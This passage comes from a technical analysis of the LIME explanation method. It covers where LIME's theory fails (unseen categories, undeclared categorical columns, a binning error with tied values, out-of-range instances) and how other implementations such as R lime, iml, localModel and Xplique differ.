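The theory fails for a category that never occurs in the training data, because its interpretable feature is 1 in the instance's own row and 0 in every other, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse. With $\lambda=1$, the feature's coefficient is half the error that the rest of the surrogate makes at the instance. If a credit model returns 0.9 for an applicant and the rest of the surrogate predicts 0.5, a job title missing from the training data gets a coefficient of 0.2, even if the model ignores job titles. Repeated runs would agree on this coefficient, so stability across runs does not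 show that the model uses the feature.

Users also have to tell LIME which columns are categorical. It treats all the others as continuous, so if a user leaves out a column of category codes, LIME would cut it at its quartiles and might query the model with a value such as 1.7, which matches no category.

The code in uithub's copy also contains an error that affects some tied values. If at least a quarter of the rows share a column's smallest value, the lowest bin has zero width. LIME should then return that value, but it returns the standardised value, 0. The error has no effect when the smallest value is 0, as in the investment-income example. But if a column counts the adults in each household and 40% of the households have one adult, LIME queries the model about households with no adults. For a linear model with slope 1, if the samples in the other bins average 2.5 adults, a one-adult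 household gets a coefficient of −2.5 instead of −1.5. The formula $a_jv_j$ still holds, but only if the bin's mean is taken to be 0 instead of 1.

### Instances outside the training range

Garreau and von Luxburg leave open what happens when the instance lies outside the training range. For numerical columns, the code puts any value above the highest quartile in the top bin and any value at or below the lowest quartile in the bottom bin, however extreme the value is. An applicant with ten times the highest income in the training set therefore gets the same limit explanation as one with an income just below that maximum, if their other bins match.

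The coefficient formulas still hold, since the samples come from inside the training range. But LIME never queries the model at incomes as high as this applicant's, except in the single row for the instance. If the model behaves differently at those incomes, the explanation won't reflect it.

### Other packages

The name LIME covers several programs, and not all the results apply to each. iml uses no bins, so it shouldn't produce the zeros and sign changes that come from binning a linear feature, and the results on average slopes are a better guide to it than the tabular formulas. In localModel, each instance has its own bins, so the result that a whole cell shares one explanation doesn't hold. The explanation can also fail to be linear in the model if the choice of bins depends on the model's outputs.

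According to R-universe's *Package 'lime'*, the R version of LIME follows the same rule for automatic feature selection as the Python package, but its default distance is Gower's, which combines numerical and categorical differences. The analysis of the Python package's default tabular weights doesn't apply to that distance. The R version also rescales the weights to a fixed total before applying its penalty, so a small total weight shouldn't by itself shrink the coefficients to zero. For images, it removes each superpixel with probability 0.5, as the Python package does, but fills the gaps with grey by default. A uniformly bright patch can therefore get a nonzero coefficient, which is impossible in the Python package when the samples are unweighted.

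Xplique, a Python package that explains neural networks, uses a ridge penalty of 2, a Euclidean distance and a kernel width of 45. Its documentation warns that a badly scaled width can push all the similarities close to zero. A fixed penalty then shrinks the explanation's coefficients toward zero as well. A kernel width copied from one package to another can therefore have a very different effect. Comparing the sum of the sample weights with the penalty is a quick way to check for this shrinkage.
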